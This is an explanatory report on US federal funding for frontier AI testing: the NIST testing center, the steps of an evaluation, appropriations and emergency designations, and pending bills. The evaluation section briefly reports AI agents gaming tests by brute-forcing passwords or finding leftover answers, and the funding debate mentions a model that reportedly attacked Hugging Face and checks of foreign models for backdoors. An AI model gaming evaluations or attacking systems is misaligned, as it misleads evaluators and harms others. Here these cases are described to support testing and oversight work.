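# Emergency federal funding for AI safety in the United States, and what the government needs to evaluate frontier AI

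## How federal money reaches AI testing

The United States government tests advanced AI models mainly through one small center in the Commerce Department, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed spending far more on AI safety, the work of finding out what harm AI systems could do and preventing it. Some want to use emergency funding, which is exempt from the ordinary budget limits. Much of the federal government's AI safety work consists of testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. How much that testing should cost and who should do it depend on what evaluators do with a model and how Congress funds programs.

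### The federal testing center

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In May 2025, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the Trump administration was about to rename it, and that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick had already promised that the government would not regulate the models, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Institute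 for Progress, a think tank that argues for a larger budget for the center, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments.

CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, in autumn 2026. An executive order had directed agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law permits, while keeping the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's current tasks. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and represents American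 interests against foreign regulation. These tasks match ETCentric's 2025 list almost word for word, so the center's work seems to have changed little with the new name.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators first narrow a general worry, such as hacking, to a question they can answer, such as whether a model working alone can break into a company's network and copy a file. The risk being tested also determines whose help they need. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, the Institute for Progress expects the center to build its tests with agencies that already have the expertise, such as the Department of Energy.

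Then they build the test. For the hacking question, they might set up a sealed network of dummy machines with known security flaws and put a secret string of text on the innermost one. A model that returns the string has broken in, so a computer can do the scoring. The Institute for Progress expects most of the center's early technical work to go into building tests like this, because it thinks a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, since the institute's report opens with a jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks. Once every new model can reach the string, the test no longer shows which models are better at hacking.

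The next step is elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software, usually called a scaffold, that passes its commands to a real machine, returns the results and keeps track of a long session. Evaluators try different scaffolds, instructions and time limits because a poor setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. They also have to decide how to handle refusals. If a model declines to attack because its developer trained it to decline, the low score measures the safeguard and reveals little about the model's ability.

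Evaluators run the test many times, since the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Even then, the score can be too high or too low. The model may have got in by trying every possible password, which a real network would have blocked, or by finding the answer where the test's builders had left it by accident. It may have failed because one of the dummy machines was down. Evaluators can only find out by reading the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did, which the Institute for Progress puts at hundreds of pages. Cheating in tests of AI agents is a common enough concern that the center has published a post about it on its research blog.

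The last step is a report for the developer, other agencies or the public. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. A careful report describes the test setups as well as the scores, because a failure shows only that the model failed with those setups.

A score also doesn't directly measure risk. Policymakers usually want to know about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. To measure uplift in hacking, evaluators would give the same target to people with and without the model, which takes longer and costs more than an automated run. NIST has published draft guidance on how to do this and is accepting public comments until February 22, 2027.

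### From request to spending

All of this needs an appropriation, a law that provides money. The process starts when the President sends Congress a budget request, which Congress doesn't have to follow. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration requested $27 million for the center.

The House and Senate are then supposed to agree on a budget resolution, which sets overall spending levels. The resolution is not a law and does not authorize anyone to spend money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's nonpartisan research staff. It limits spending by giving each chamber's Appropriations Committee a total, called an allocation, which the committee divides among twelve subcommittees that each write one spending bill. If the chambers never agree on a resolution, they often set the limits another way, such as through a "deeming resolution"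 that stands in for the missing one (Gorman, 2026).

The center's money comes from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch* lists that bill at $78.0 billion for 2026 and the House committee's allotment for 2027 at $77.3 billion. The center's $10 million appropriation for 2026 is about one dollar in 7,800 of that year's total, so doubling it would barely affect the rest of the bill. But because the ceiling is falling slightly, any money appropriators add for AI testing has to come from something else in the bill, and a program costing billions would require deep cuts to other programs.

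An authorization creates a program or permits spending up to a set level, but it does not provide the money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

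Even if the bill authorizing $100 million had become law, it would not have given the center any more money to spend. The Appropriations Committees, which have different members from the committees that authorize programs and work under their own spending ceilings, would still have had to put the money into a spending bill. They could have provided all of it, a tenth of it or nothing. Congress can also fund a program before authorizing it. It appropriated up to $10 million for the center for 2026 before it had passed a law establishing the center.

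When the yearly funding bills are late, as they often are, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that generally keeps agencies at their previous funding level. The current one expires on December 11, 2026. At the end of November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished the twelve bills and that another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. If Congress passes nothing, agencies without funding must suspend nonessential work. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget counts three such shutdowns in fiscal year 2026, not all of which affected the whole government.

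Stopgap funding makes it hard for agencies to start or expand programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) holds agencies to the 2026 rate (section 101) and forbids them to use the money for any project that had no funding in 2026 (section 104). The same text makes some exceptions, allowing the Census Bureau to spend faster to prepare for the 2030 count and the FBI to spend faster ahead of the 2028 Olympics. A large new testing program would need its own exception. Without one, the center continues at the rate of its 2026 appropriation, regardless of what the President has requested or what the House Science Committee would permit.

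Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation to provide new money in the middle of a year without waiting for the regular yearly spending bills, as it did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A stopgap funding bill's ban on new projects does not apply to a supplemental, because the ban covers only the money in the stopgap itself.

### The emergency designation

An emergency designation exempts an appropriation from ordinary budget limits. Congress can apply it to money in a regular yearly bill as well as in a supplemental one. For example, the Commerce, Justice and Science bill for 2024 included $234 million in emergency money for research equipment and facilities at the National Science Foundation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act’s Discretionary Spending Limits* (2025).

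Congress designates money as emergency funding in the text of a bill. When there are legal caps on spending, the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires Congress to do this account by account, and the President must then designate the money as well. Congress typically words the bill so that the President has to accept all of the designated amounts or none. The Act does not define an emergency, so Congress and the President can designate any sum for any purpose they agree on.

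Any senator can object to an emergency designation, and keeping it then takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. If the objection succeeds, the money stays in the bill but counts against budget limits (Aherne, 2023, *Budget Enforcement Rules*).

An emergency designation therefore helps only when spending is capped. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets through appropriations, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Breaking a cap would have triggered automatic cuts across most of the programs under it. For 2024, the cap on nondefense spending was about $704 billion, and emergency designations allowed Congress to exceed it by $56.5 billion. Those caps have expired, and none applies to 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Status of Discretionary Appropriation Legislation* (2026). The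 Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget finds no enforceable caps for 2027 either.

The remaining limits are those Congress sets for itself, chiefly the committee allocations. Aherne explains that the emergency provisions of the 1985 Act do not apply when there are no legal caps, so Congress has put similar provisions in its budget resolutions. Following that practice, section 114 of the stopgap text cancels the old designations on money carried over from 2026 and redesignates it under the 2022 budget resolution in the Senate and under the House's own enforcement measures in the House.

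For an appropriator, the emergency label has much the same effect as before. If the House subcommittee wanted $1 billion for AI testing in its 2027 bill, it would ordinarily have to cut $1 billion from other programs to stay within its $77.3 billion limit. The label would let it add the money without those cuts, and the bill would still count as $77.3 billion. The Congressional Budget Office leaves emergency money out of the totals it reports for this purpose, as do the Senate budget figures in the Congressional Record (2026).

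It is less clear how much of the old procedure still applies. The rule that the President must also designate the money as emergency spending came from the 1985 Act, so without caps it seems to apply only where Congress writes it into the bill. Aherne ties the current 60-vote test to the same Act. But several earlier budget resolutions, as late as the one for 2018, had the same test, so a sponsor of emergency AI spending would be unwise to plan on a simple majority.

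Emergency money adds to the deficit like any other appropriation, and the emergency label doesn't speed up an agency's hiring or buying once the money arrives. Congress provided little new emergency money in the regular bills for fiscal year 2026. As of February 3, 2026, the Congressional Budget Office counted about $66 billion in emergency money for the year, nearly all of it from laws passed in earlier years.

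## The case for emergency spending on a national scale

Developers release new AI models every few months, while a federal agency that wants to start a program has to wait for a budget request, a spending bill and often one or more stopgap bills. Supporters of emergency spending think AI will advance too quickly for any program funded this way to keep up. They want Congress to approve extra money within weeks, as it does after a hurricane, or to fund research on a larger scale than ordinary yearly bills allow, as it does in a race with a rival power.

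The testing center is a good example of the delay they mean. Two months into fiscal year 2027, it is still funded at its 2026 rate, just over a third of what the administration requested for this year. But the best-known proposal for emergency spending is thousands of times larger than the center's budget, and it grew out of a plan to pay for AI research in general.

### The 2021 commission

The figure that dominates this debate, $32 billion a year, comes from *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set up the commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise it on AI and national security. The commission wanted Congress to double spending on non-defense AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026.

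The government spent just under $1 billion on this research in 2020. Working back from the target gives about $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. More than three-quarters of the money would have come in the last two years. The commissioners proposed a separate increase for the military, to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). VentureBeat reported that they called a $40 billion investment in AI research a "modest down payment" and compared the attitude they wanted to the one that built the interstate highways.

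The commissioners proposed the plan partly because they thought the United States could lose its lead in AI to China, whose government directs the technology's development. They called the lack of urgency in Washington dangerous. They also worried that American AI research depended on too few companies. Universities lost 131 professors to industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 professors took a second post at a company. Large technology companies bought nine in ten of Silicon Valley's AI startups between 2013 and 2018. Company research concentrated on machine learning, which left other approaches short of money. The commissioners wanted the government to pay for work that companies had little reason to do.

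Safety plays a small part in this proposal. The commissioners included NIST among the agencies that should get more money, and they wanted researchers outside the big companies to have access to testing facilities. But they chose $32 billion because it would bring federal spending on AI research close to federal spending on biomedical research. The figure is therefore a benchmark for a whole field of science, and is of little use for estimating what it would cost to find out whether a model is dangerous. The commissioners wanted AI research funding to grow more than thirtyfold in six years. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, took ten years to grow from $30 billion to $41 billion.

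*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a better argument for connecting a research surge to safety. It makes the standard economic case that companies underinvest in research that mostly benefits others. Its examples include cybersecurity and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If CSIS is right, a large research budget could produce better evaluation methods even if no one planned it for that purpose. The amount of safety research would depend on how much of the budget agencies set aside for it, which the commission's headline figure does not specify.

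The commissioners asked for "sustained resources" and a higher level of spending every year. The idea of using emergency appropriations to reach that level came from the Senate three years later.

### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group held nine forums with more than 150 experts. On May 15, 2024, it published the resulting report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate AI roadmap.

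The senators wanted the regular budget process to reach the commission's level as soon as possible. They gave that level as "at least $32 billion per year" for non-defense AI innovation. In the meantime, they wanted the Senate Appropriations Committee to draft emergency appropriations to fill the gap between current spending and that level.

Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, put non-defense AI research spending at about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, of which only $1.8 billion went to work with AI at its core. Emergency money would therefore have to cover about $29 billion of the $32 billion a year the senators requested. Some news coverage made the request look much smaller. *Senators Urge $32 Billion in Emergency Spending on AI*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, gave the sum as $32 billion over three years, about a third of what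 the senators wrote.

Schumer also expected defense programs to get roughly as much as the civilian ones, which would bring the total to around $60 billion a year. Congress can spend on that scale, and in 2024 it provided nearly as much in emergency money for nondefense programs.

The spending caps for 2024 and 2025 were a practical reason to use the emergency label. Ambrose judged that AI research could hardly grow under them without some special measure. The senators also believed the need was urgent. "We do believe it's emergency funding," Schumer said. Heinrich told the Associated Press that the United States had the lead "at this moment in time" and that this would shape its relations with allies and rivals for a long time. Rounds argued that the money would pay for itself through cures for some cancers and weapons that might help the country avoid a war. The senators did discuss dangers,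 including AI-assisted bioweapons, but they justified the money mostly by competition and benefits, which are reasons to build AI quickly.

The senators also had a precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, of which Schumer had been a key architect. The law provided emergency money for semiconductor factories and research, but only authorized a great deal of other science spending, leaving later Congresses to provide the money. By 2024 they had still not provided much of it, which illustrates the case for emergency spending. The senators put the unfunded programs on their list for emergency appropriations.

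The roadmap lists twelve items for civilian emergency funding. The broadest is a government-wide research effort, which includes a project to prepare data for AI. Other research money would go to the unfunded science programs, the design of advanced AI chips, robotics, AI for critical infrastructure, an automated testbed for discovering new materials, "grand challenge" competitions, and the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers computing power and data. The remaining money would go to the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, NIST, security grants for local election offices, and better government computer systems.

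Another twelve items concern defense. They include research at the Pentagon's advanced projects agency (DARPA), supercomputers, a shared command network, better use of sensor data, AI tools for weapons operators, joint development with allies, and software for logistics and purchasing. The other defense items and two of the civilian ones have at least some connection to safety or testing.

| Roadmap item | List | The part that concerns safety or testing | What else the item covers |
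|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Civilian | AI testing and evaluation infrastructure; the AI Safety Institute | Overdue maintenance of NIST's buildings |
| Cross-government research | Civilian | Research on transparency, explainability, privacy and security | Biotechnology, computing, robotics, materials |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Defense | Testbeds and tools for evaluating models | Nothing else |
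| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Defense | Assessing and reducing threats that AI makes worse | Nothing else |
| Chemical and biological synthesis | Defense | Safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens | Better AI-assisted synthesis |
| Autonomy in military platforms | Defense | "Secure and trustworthy" algorithms | The autonomous systems themselves |

Only three of the 24 items are mainly about testing AI or limiting the harm it could do, and that is if we count the NIST item, which also covers building repairs. The materials testbed isn't one of the three because it uses AI to test materials. None of the 24 items has its own dollar figure, so Congress could have provided the full $32 billion a year and given the AI Safety Institute either $10 million or $1 billion of it, consistent with what the senators wrote.

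In the roadmap's separate chapter on safeguarding against AI risks, the senators urged companies to test their models thoroughly and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. They also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. But they attached no money to these requests, so the chapter would have added to the government's testing work without paying for it.

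### What Congress funded afterwards

Congress passed no emergency bill for AI research. In fiscal year 2025 the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research, by CSIS's count, compared with the $16 billion in the commission's plan. In 2023 spending was only about $1 billion behind the pace the plan implies, but it barely grew over the next two years, when it was supposed to quadruple.

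NIST did better than most of the items on the senators' list, although its money came through a regular annual appropriations bill. Its total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion in fiscal year 2026, including up to $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the increase. Of the $55 million, $10 million was for the testing center, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked appropriators to prioritize NIST's AI work.

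The center is the one testing body that the senators named for emergency money, but its budget has stayed flat since the roadmap came out, while its parent agency's has grown by more than half. FedScoop reports that the center's $10 million for 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years, and the roadmap came out more than halfway through the first of those years.

Congress also funded some of the proposed work on data for AI. In July 2025 it gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare its scientific data for machine learning and to start building self-improving AI models for science and engineering, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. Republicans passed that law through reconciliation, which lets a simple Senate majority pass budget legislation outside the regular spending bills, without an emergency designation. But this money pays for building more capable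 AI, and none of the listed tasks involves testing models for danger.

The defense items are harder to trace. The Pentagon's money for 2026 came in a package of five regular bills, which the House passed 217 to 214 that February. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as carrying AI provisions. It is difficult to judge whether provisions like these met the senators' requests, because items such as "increased funding" for DARPA's AI work specify no amount.

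The emergency plan faced obstacles from the start. The senators had not written a bill, leaving that to the Appropriations Committee and the committees responsible for each program. Schumer said at the launch that the group would "figure out the best way to get it done". They also needed the support of the House, where Republicans held the majority and Speaker Mike Johnson had set up a separate task force on AI. Schumer had not yet discussed the funding with Johnson. It was also an election year, and SecurityWeek reported that any AI legislation would likely be difficult to pass.

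Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of its schedule in January 2025. That probably ended the plan, since its main sponsor could no longer bring it to a vote. The spending caps expired later that year, which removed much of the practical reason for the emergency label. The House task force had credited America's lead in AI to decades of "continued and consistent federal investments", in a passage that CSIS quotes. That is an argument for more research money, but it fits the yearly spending bills better than an emergency bill.

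### Emergency money in 2025 and 2026

No member of Congress appears to have proposed emergency or supplemental money specifically for AI safety in 2025 or 2026, though a small provision in a long bill would be easy to miss. The 2024 roadmap remains the most prominent proposal of its kind. Members who want to expand the testing center have mostly used regular legislation, such as Representative Jay Obernolte's authorization bill. When the House Science Committee voted on that bill in June 2026, its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount, according to Roll Call.

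The White House had an obvious opportunity to request emergency money for AI safety that same month. On June 24 it sent Congress a supplemental request for $87.6 billion, mainly for the military and the war with Iran. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) lists every item, and none is for AI safety, NIST or the testing center. The only money for any agency in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill is $40 million for the FBI. The closest item to AI is $5.1 billion for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy" at the Pentagon. The letter doesn't break that sum down, so some of it could pay for testing military AI systems, but it would not pay for evaluations of commercial models at the Commerce Department.

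The request was not limited to emergencies in the everyday sense. War costs made up a third of it, according to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*. The rest included $10 billion for farmers, $1 billion for Penn Station in New York, $500 million to restore the seawall and the World War II Memorial in Washington, and $300 million for elevators and related repairs in federal buildings. Since the request covered items like these, it could also have included AI testing. The administration evidently did not see the center's budget as equally urgent, although it had asked for nearly three times as much for the center in its regular budget request.

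Even war funding was hard to pass. On July 22 the House adopted a Republican-only budget plan of $95 billion for the Iran war and other White House priorities by 216 votes to 214. ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the plan a long shot and said conservatives were wary because nothing in it offset the cost. An AI package of $29 billion a year would face the same objection, and its sponsors could not argue that troops in the field needed the money.

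Politicians increasingly talk about an AI emergency, but they usually don't mean the budget. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced on the Senate floor that AI is a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that the speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. A presidential declaration would give the president special powers under existing laws, but Congress would still have to appropriate any new money for testing.

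Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. A regulator that reviewed every advanced model would need many evaluators, so the bill implies a large testing program. Companies also couldn't resume development until the regulator was ready, which would put more pressure on Congress to fund it quickly than any budget label does.

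Other bills would give the government emergency powers to act against a dangerous model. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government would have to establish that the model was dangerous before giving such an order, and evaluators can't develop good tests in the middle of a crisis. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own shutdown bill. No vote had been scheduled on his bill, Sanders's, or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The same week, a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to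 postpone the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and decide which bills get votes, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill. But a supplemental appropriation for AI safety would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

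### Whether a one-time sum fits the work

Even if the need is urgent, that doesn't by itself justify providing the money in one emergency bill, because most of the cost of testing AI recurs every year. Evaluators draw salaries, and every new model needs new test runs and attempts at elicitation. Supporters of a larger center give their estimates as yearly amounts. Obernolte has said that the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop, and the Institute for Progress puts the minimum for the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan at $84 million a year. Even the commission and the four senators set their $32 billion target as a yearly level.

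Congress can avoid part of this problem by making a single appropriation last for several years. If the center needs the estimated $84 million a year and keeps its $10 million from the regular bill, it would need another $74 million a year, or $370 million over five years before inflation. That is less than the White House requested for the seawall and the memorial. The center could then plan ahead without worrying about each new stopgap.

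In the sixth year, the center would lose almost 90 percent of its budget unless appropriators raised its regular funding more than eightfold. Staff would see this coming, and the center would probably lose people well before the money ran out. Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a government post will want to know if the post will still exist in a few years. The senators' plan addressed this in principle by using emergency money only until the regular budget caught up. But the regular budget for AI research hardly moved, and a program that had hired staff based on the roadmap would have been left without enough money.

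The center also probably doesn't need the emergency label. An extra $74 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the House committee's limit for the 2027 Commerce, Justice and Science bill, and appropriators move larger sums between programs every year. The label matters far more for the $29 billion a year that the senators wanted, because no subcommittee could free up that much by cutting other programs. But most of that money was for research, chips and government modernization, so the argument for emergency funding is strongest for the spending least related to safety.

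A one-time sum makes more sense for things the government buys once. The center could spend it on secure computers, sealed test networks, laboratory space and the first version of its tests. One-time money would also suit the testbeds that the senators wanted for the National Nuclear Security Administration. The 2022 chip funding worked similarly, since a company builds a factory once and then runs it on its own revenue. A testing center has no revenue to replace the grant when it ends, so even a well-equipped one would need a larger yearly budget for the people who use the equipment.

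An emergency bill would currently save almost no time. Congress has yet to finish the regular bills for 2027, so appropriators could add the money to the Commerce, Justice and Science bill and have it reach the center at about the same time as a supplemental. If the money is left out of that bill, the next regular increase would be for fiscal year 2028. It would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, and several months later if Congress relied on stopgaps again. A supplemental passed early in 2027 would let the center start spending that spring, roughly six months to a year sooner, which is a long time when developers release several models a year.

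The comparison with disasters also gives only limited support to the case for emergency funding. A hurricane ends and Congress can estimate the cost of repairs, but nobody can estimate when the government will be done testing AI models. Congress also funds the Federal Emergency Management Agency through regular spending bills every year, and adds emergency money when a storm's costs exceed the agency's budget. For AI, the same approach would mean a permanent testing center that gets extra money for sudden needs, such as a new model with abilities that the center's existing tests can't measure.

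The comparison with a strategic race is stronger. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States was spending 1.3 percent of its economic output on federal research and development, according to figures cited by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and by 1964 it was spending 1.86 percent. Fear of a rival can therefore raise research spending a great deal, but the increase took seven years, and by 2017 the share had fallen to 0.61 percent, lower than in 1953.

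## The case for steady funding of a permanent testing center

Supporters of steady funding want AI testing to avoid the kind of rise and fall that federal research spending went through after Sputnik. They would establish the center in law, give it a reliable budget, and let it grow over time. They also argue that testing becomes more useful with repetition. Evaluators who have run similar hacking tests on every major model for three years can compare the results to tell how fast the danger is growing, which a new team cannot do even with a large budget.

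In April 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations urged House appropriators to raise yearly funding for NIST and its testing center, but did not propose an amount. They argued that NIST is the right home for AI testing because it has done impartial measurement work for more than a century, and that the country needs sound test methods before it can govern AI well. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software trade association, so support for the center extends beyond safety groups.

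The center's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, and a steady budget can still be too small. Supporters want funding that is both larger and dependable, but some of the bills in Congress would achieve only one of these goals.

### What $27 million would buy

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* breaks down the $27 million that the administration requested for the center. NIST puts the center's existing base at $11 million, a little more than Congress appropriated, so NIST may already be adding some of its other AI money. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models.

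NIST would create 34 posts, most of them for scientists and engineers earning about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Two are for specialists in offensive hacking. None is titled biologist or chemist, although NIST cites chemical and biological threats as a reason for the increase. Because hiring takes time, NIST expects the equivalent of only 25 full-time workers in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million, and most of the rest of the increase would go to research contracts, outside services, utilities and equipment.

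NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029 if it receives the funding increase, compared with four and then five if it doesn't. Twelve reports a year would still leave many new models without a public evaluation, though the count excludes any results that the center shares only with developers or other agencies. The forecast runs to 2031 and depends on Congress providing the higher amount every year.

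Lack of money may not have been the center's only constraint. NIST's AI program received $51 million in 2025 but committed only $38 million of it, and had the equivalent of 67 full-time workers for 81 posts. The administration froze most federal hiring for much of that year, which may explain the gap. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work and don't show whether the testing center had money left over. But they suggest that a sudden large sum in 2025 would have gone unspent for a while, which is an argument for gradual growth.

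Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has acknowledged both problems. At a House hearing on July 22, 2026, he said that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He added that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty" in government. Short stays would make a dependable budget more important, because the center would have to refill the same posts every few years.

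Obernolte, who was questioning Kratsios, thought the amount "truly needed when the dust settles" would be "closer to $100 million a year", nearly four times the President's request. Obernolte supported the point with an incident OpenAI had disclosed the day before, in which one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Kratsios also told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In NIST's request, AI is the only program that would grow faster than inflation. Biotechnology would lose 35 percent of its funding, and cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million. The center's tests draw on expertise in these fields, so if the center grows while NIST shrinks, it might have to hire or contract for skills that it could otherwise find elsewhere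 in the agency.

### Bills to write the center into law

The Commerce Department created the center and has changed its name and mission without an act of Congress. A future secretary could shrink or close it in much the same way. A law would make that harder, as another NIST program shows. Congress established the Manufacturing Extension Partnership by law in the 1980s to help small and medium-sized manufacturers. The administration wants to end its $175 million in federal funding, but the House bill for 2027 keeps the full amount, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But the partnership also has support from members of Congress across the country because it has local centers in every state, which the testing center lacks.

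Four proposals in 2026 would have given the center a legal basis. The oldest is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced in February. It would also create testbeds with the national laboratories and make it easier to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk. News coverage of the bill's introduction includes no dollar amount for the center.

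The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, and it had broad industry support. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the yearly defense policy bill but failed after a few Republicans objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. One of them was Ted Cruz of Texas, who now chairs the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, will probably take over as chair when her party gains control of the Senate in January, which should improve the bill's chances.

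In the House, Ted Lieu drafted a much broader AI package, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026). It would authorize $10 million for the center in 2027 and nothing for later years, and the center's legal basis would expire after six years. The bill would protect the existing center without expanding it, and would give it no regulatory powers and no authority to make companies share data with it. Lieu and Obernolte had led the House's AI task force together, and the package overlaps with Obernolte's proposals on research and education.

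The most ambitious plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2029. Only part of this would go to testing, because the draft gives the center 27 duties, including licensing private auditors, listing high-priority occupations for training, and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. The money would also have to pay for handling safety reports from developers.

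Obernolte and Trahan's draft would make the center's funding more dependable. Any appropriation would stay available until spent, so the center would not lose money if hiring was slow one year. The center could also charge fees to licensed auditors and large frontier developers, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already runs on fees this way. The draft defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If five of them split $100 million in fees equally, each would pay $20 million, which is about 4 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a far smaller share for the largest.

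Fees could keep the center open during a government shutdown and protect it from the spending limits in a stopgap funding bill. But the center would first have to set the fees through a formal rule, with time for public comment, which would delay the money. The funding would also depend on a handful of companies. The larger problem is that the whole section, including the fee account, would expire three years after enactment, so an evaluator who joined in the second year would have no more job security than one on a temporary grant.

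Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also lift the cap of 15 people whom NIST can appoint under a special authority for critical technical experts, and allow salaries up to the Vice President's. Given Kratsios's account of how hard it is to recruit, this could help the center more than spending the same money at ordinary federal salaries. However, the draft also includes a plan to override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Members who support the center but want to keep those laws would have to decide which matters more to them.

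Obernolte's other bill, H.R. 9363, is narrower and has gone further, with the House Science Committee approving it in June. It would authorize $20 million a year, $7 million less than the President requested for 2027. House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, but the House routinely waives them, so the bill probably wouldn't prevent Congress from providing $27 million. The lower figure could still do harm if appropriators treated it as the center's agreed budget, particularly since it would stay the same for six years.

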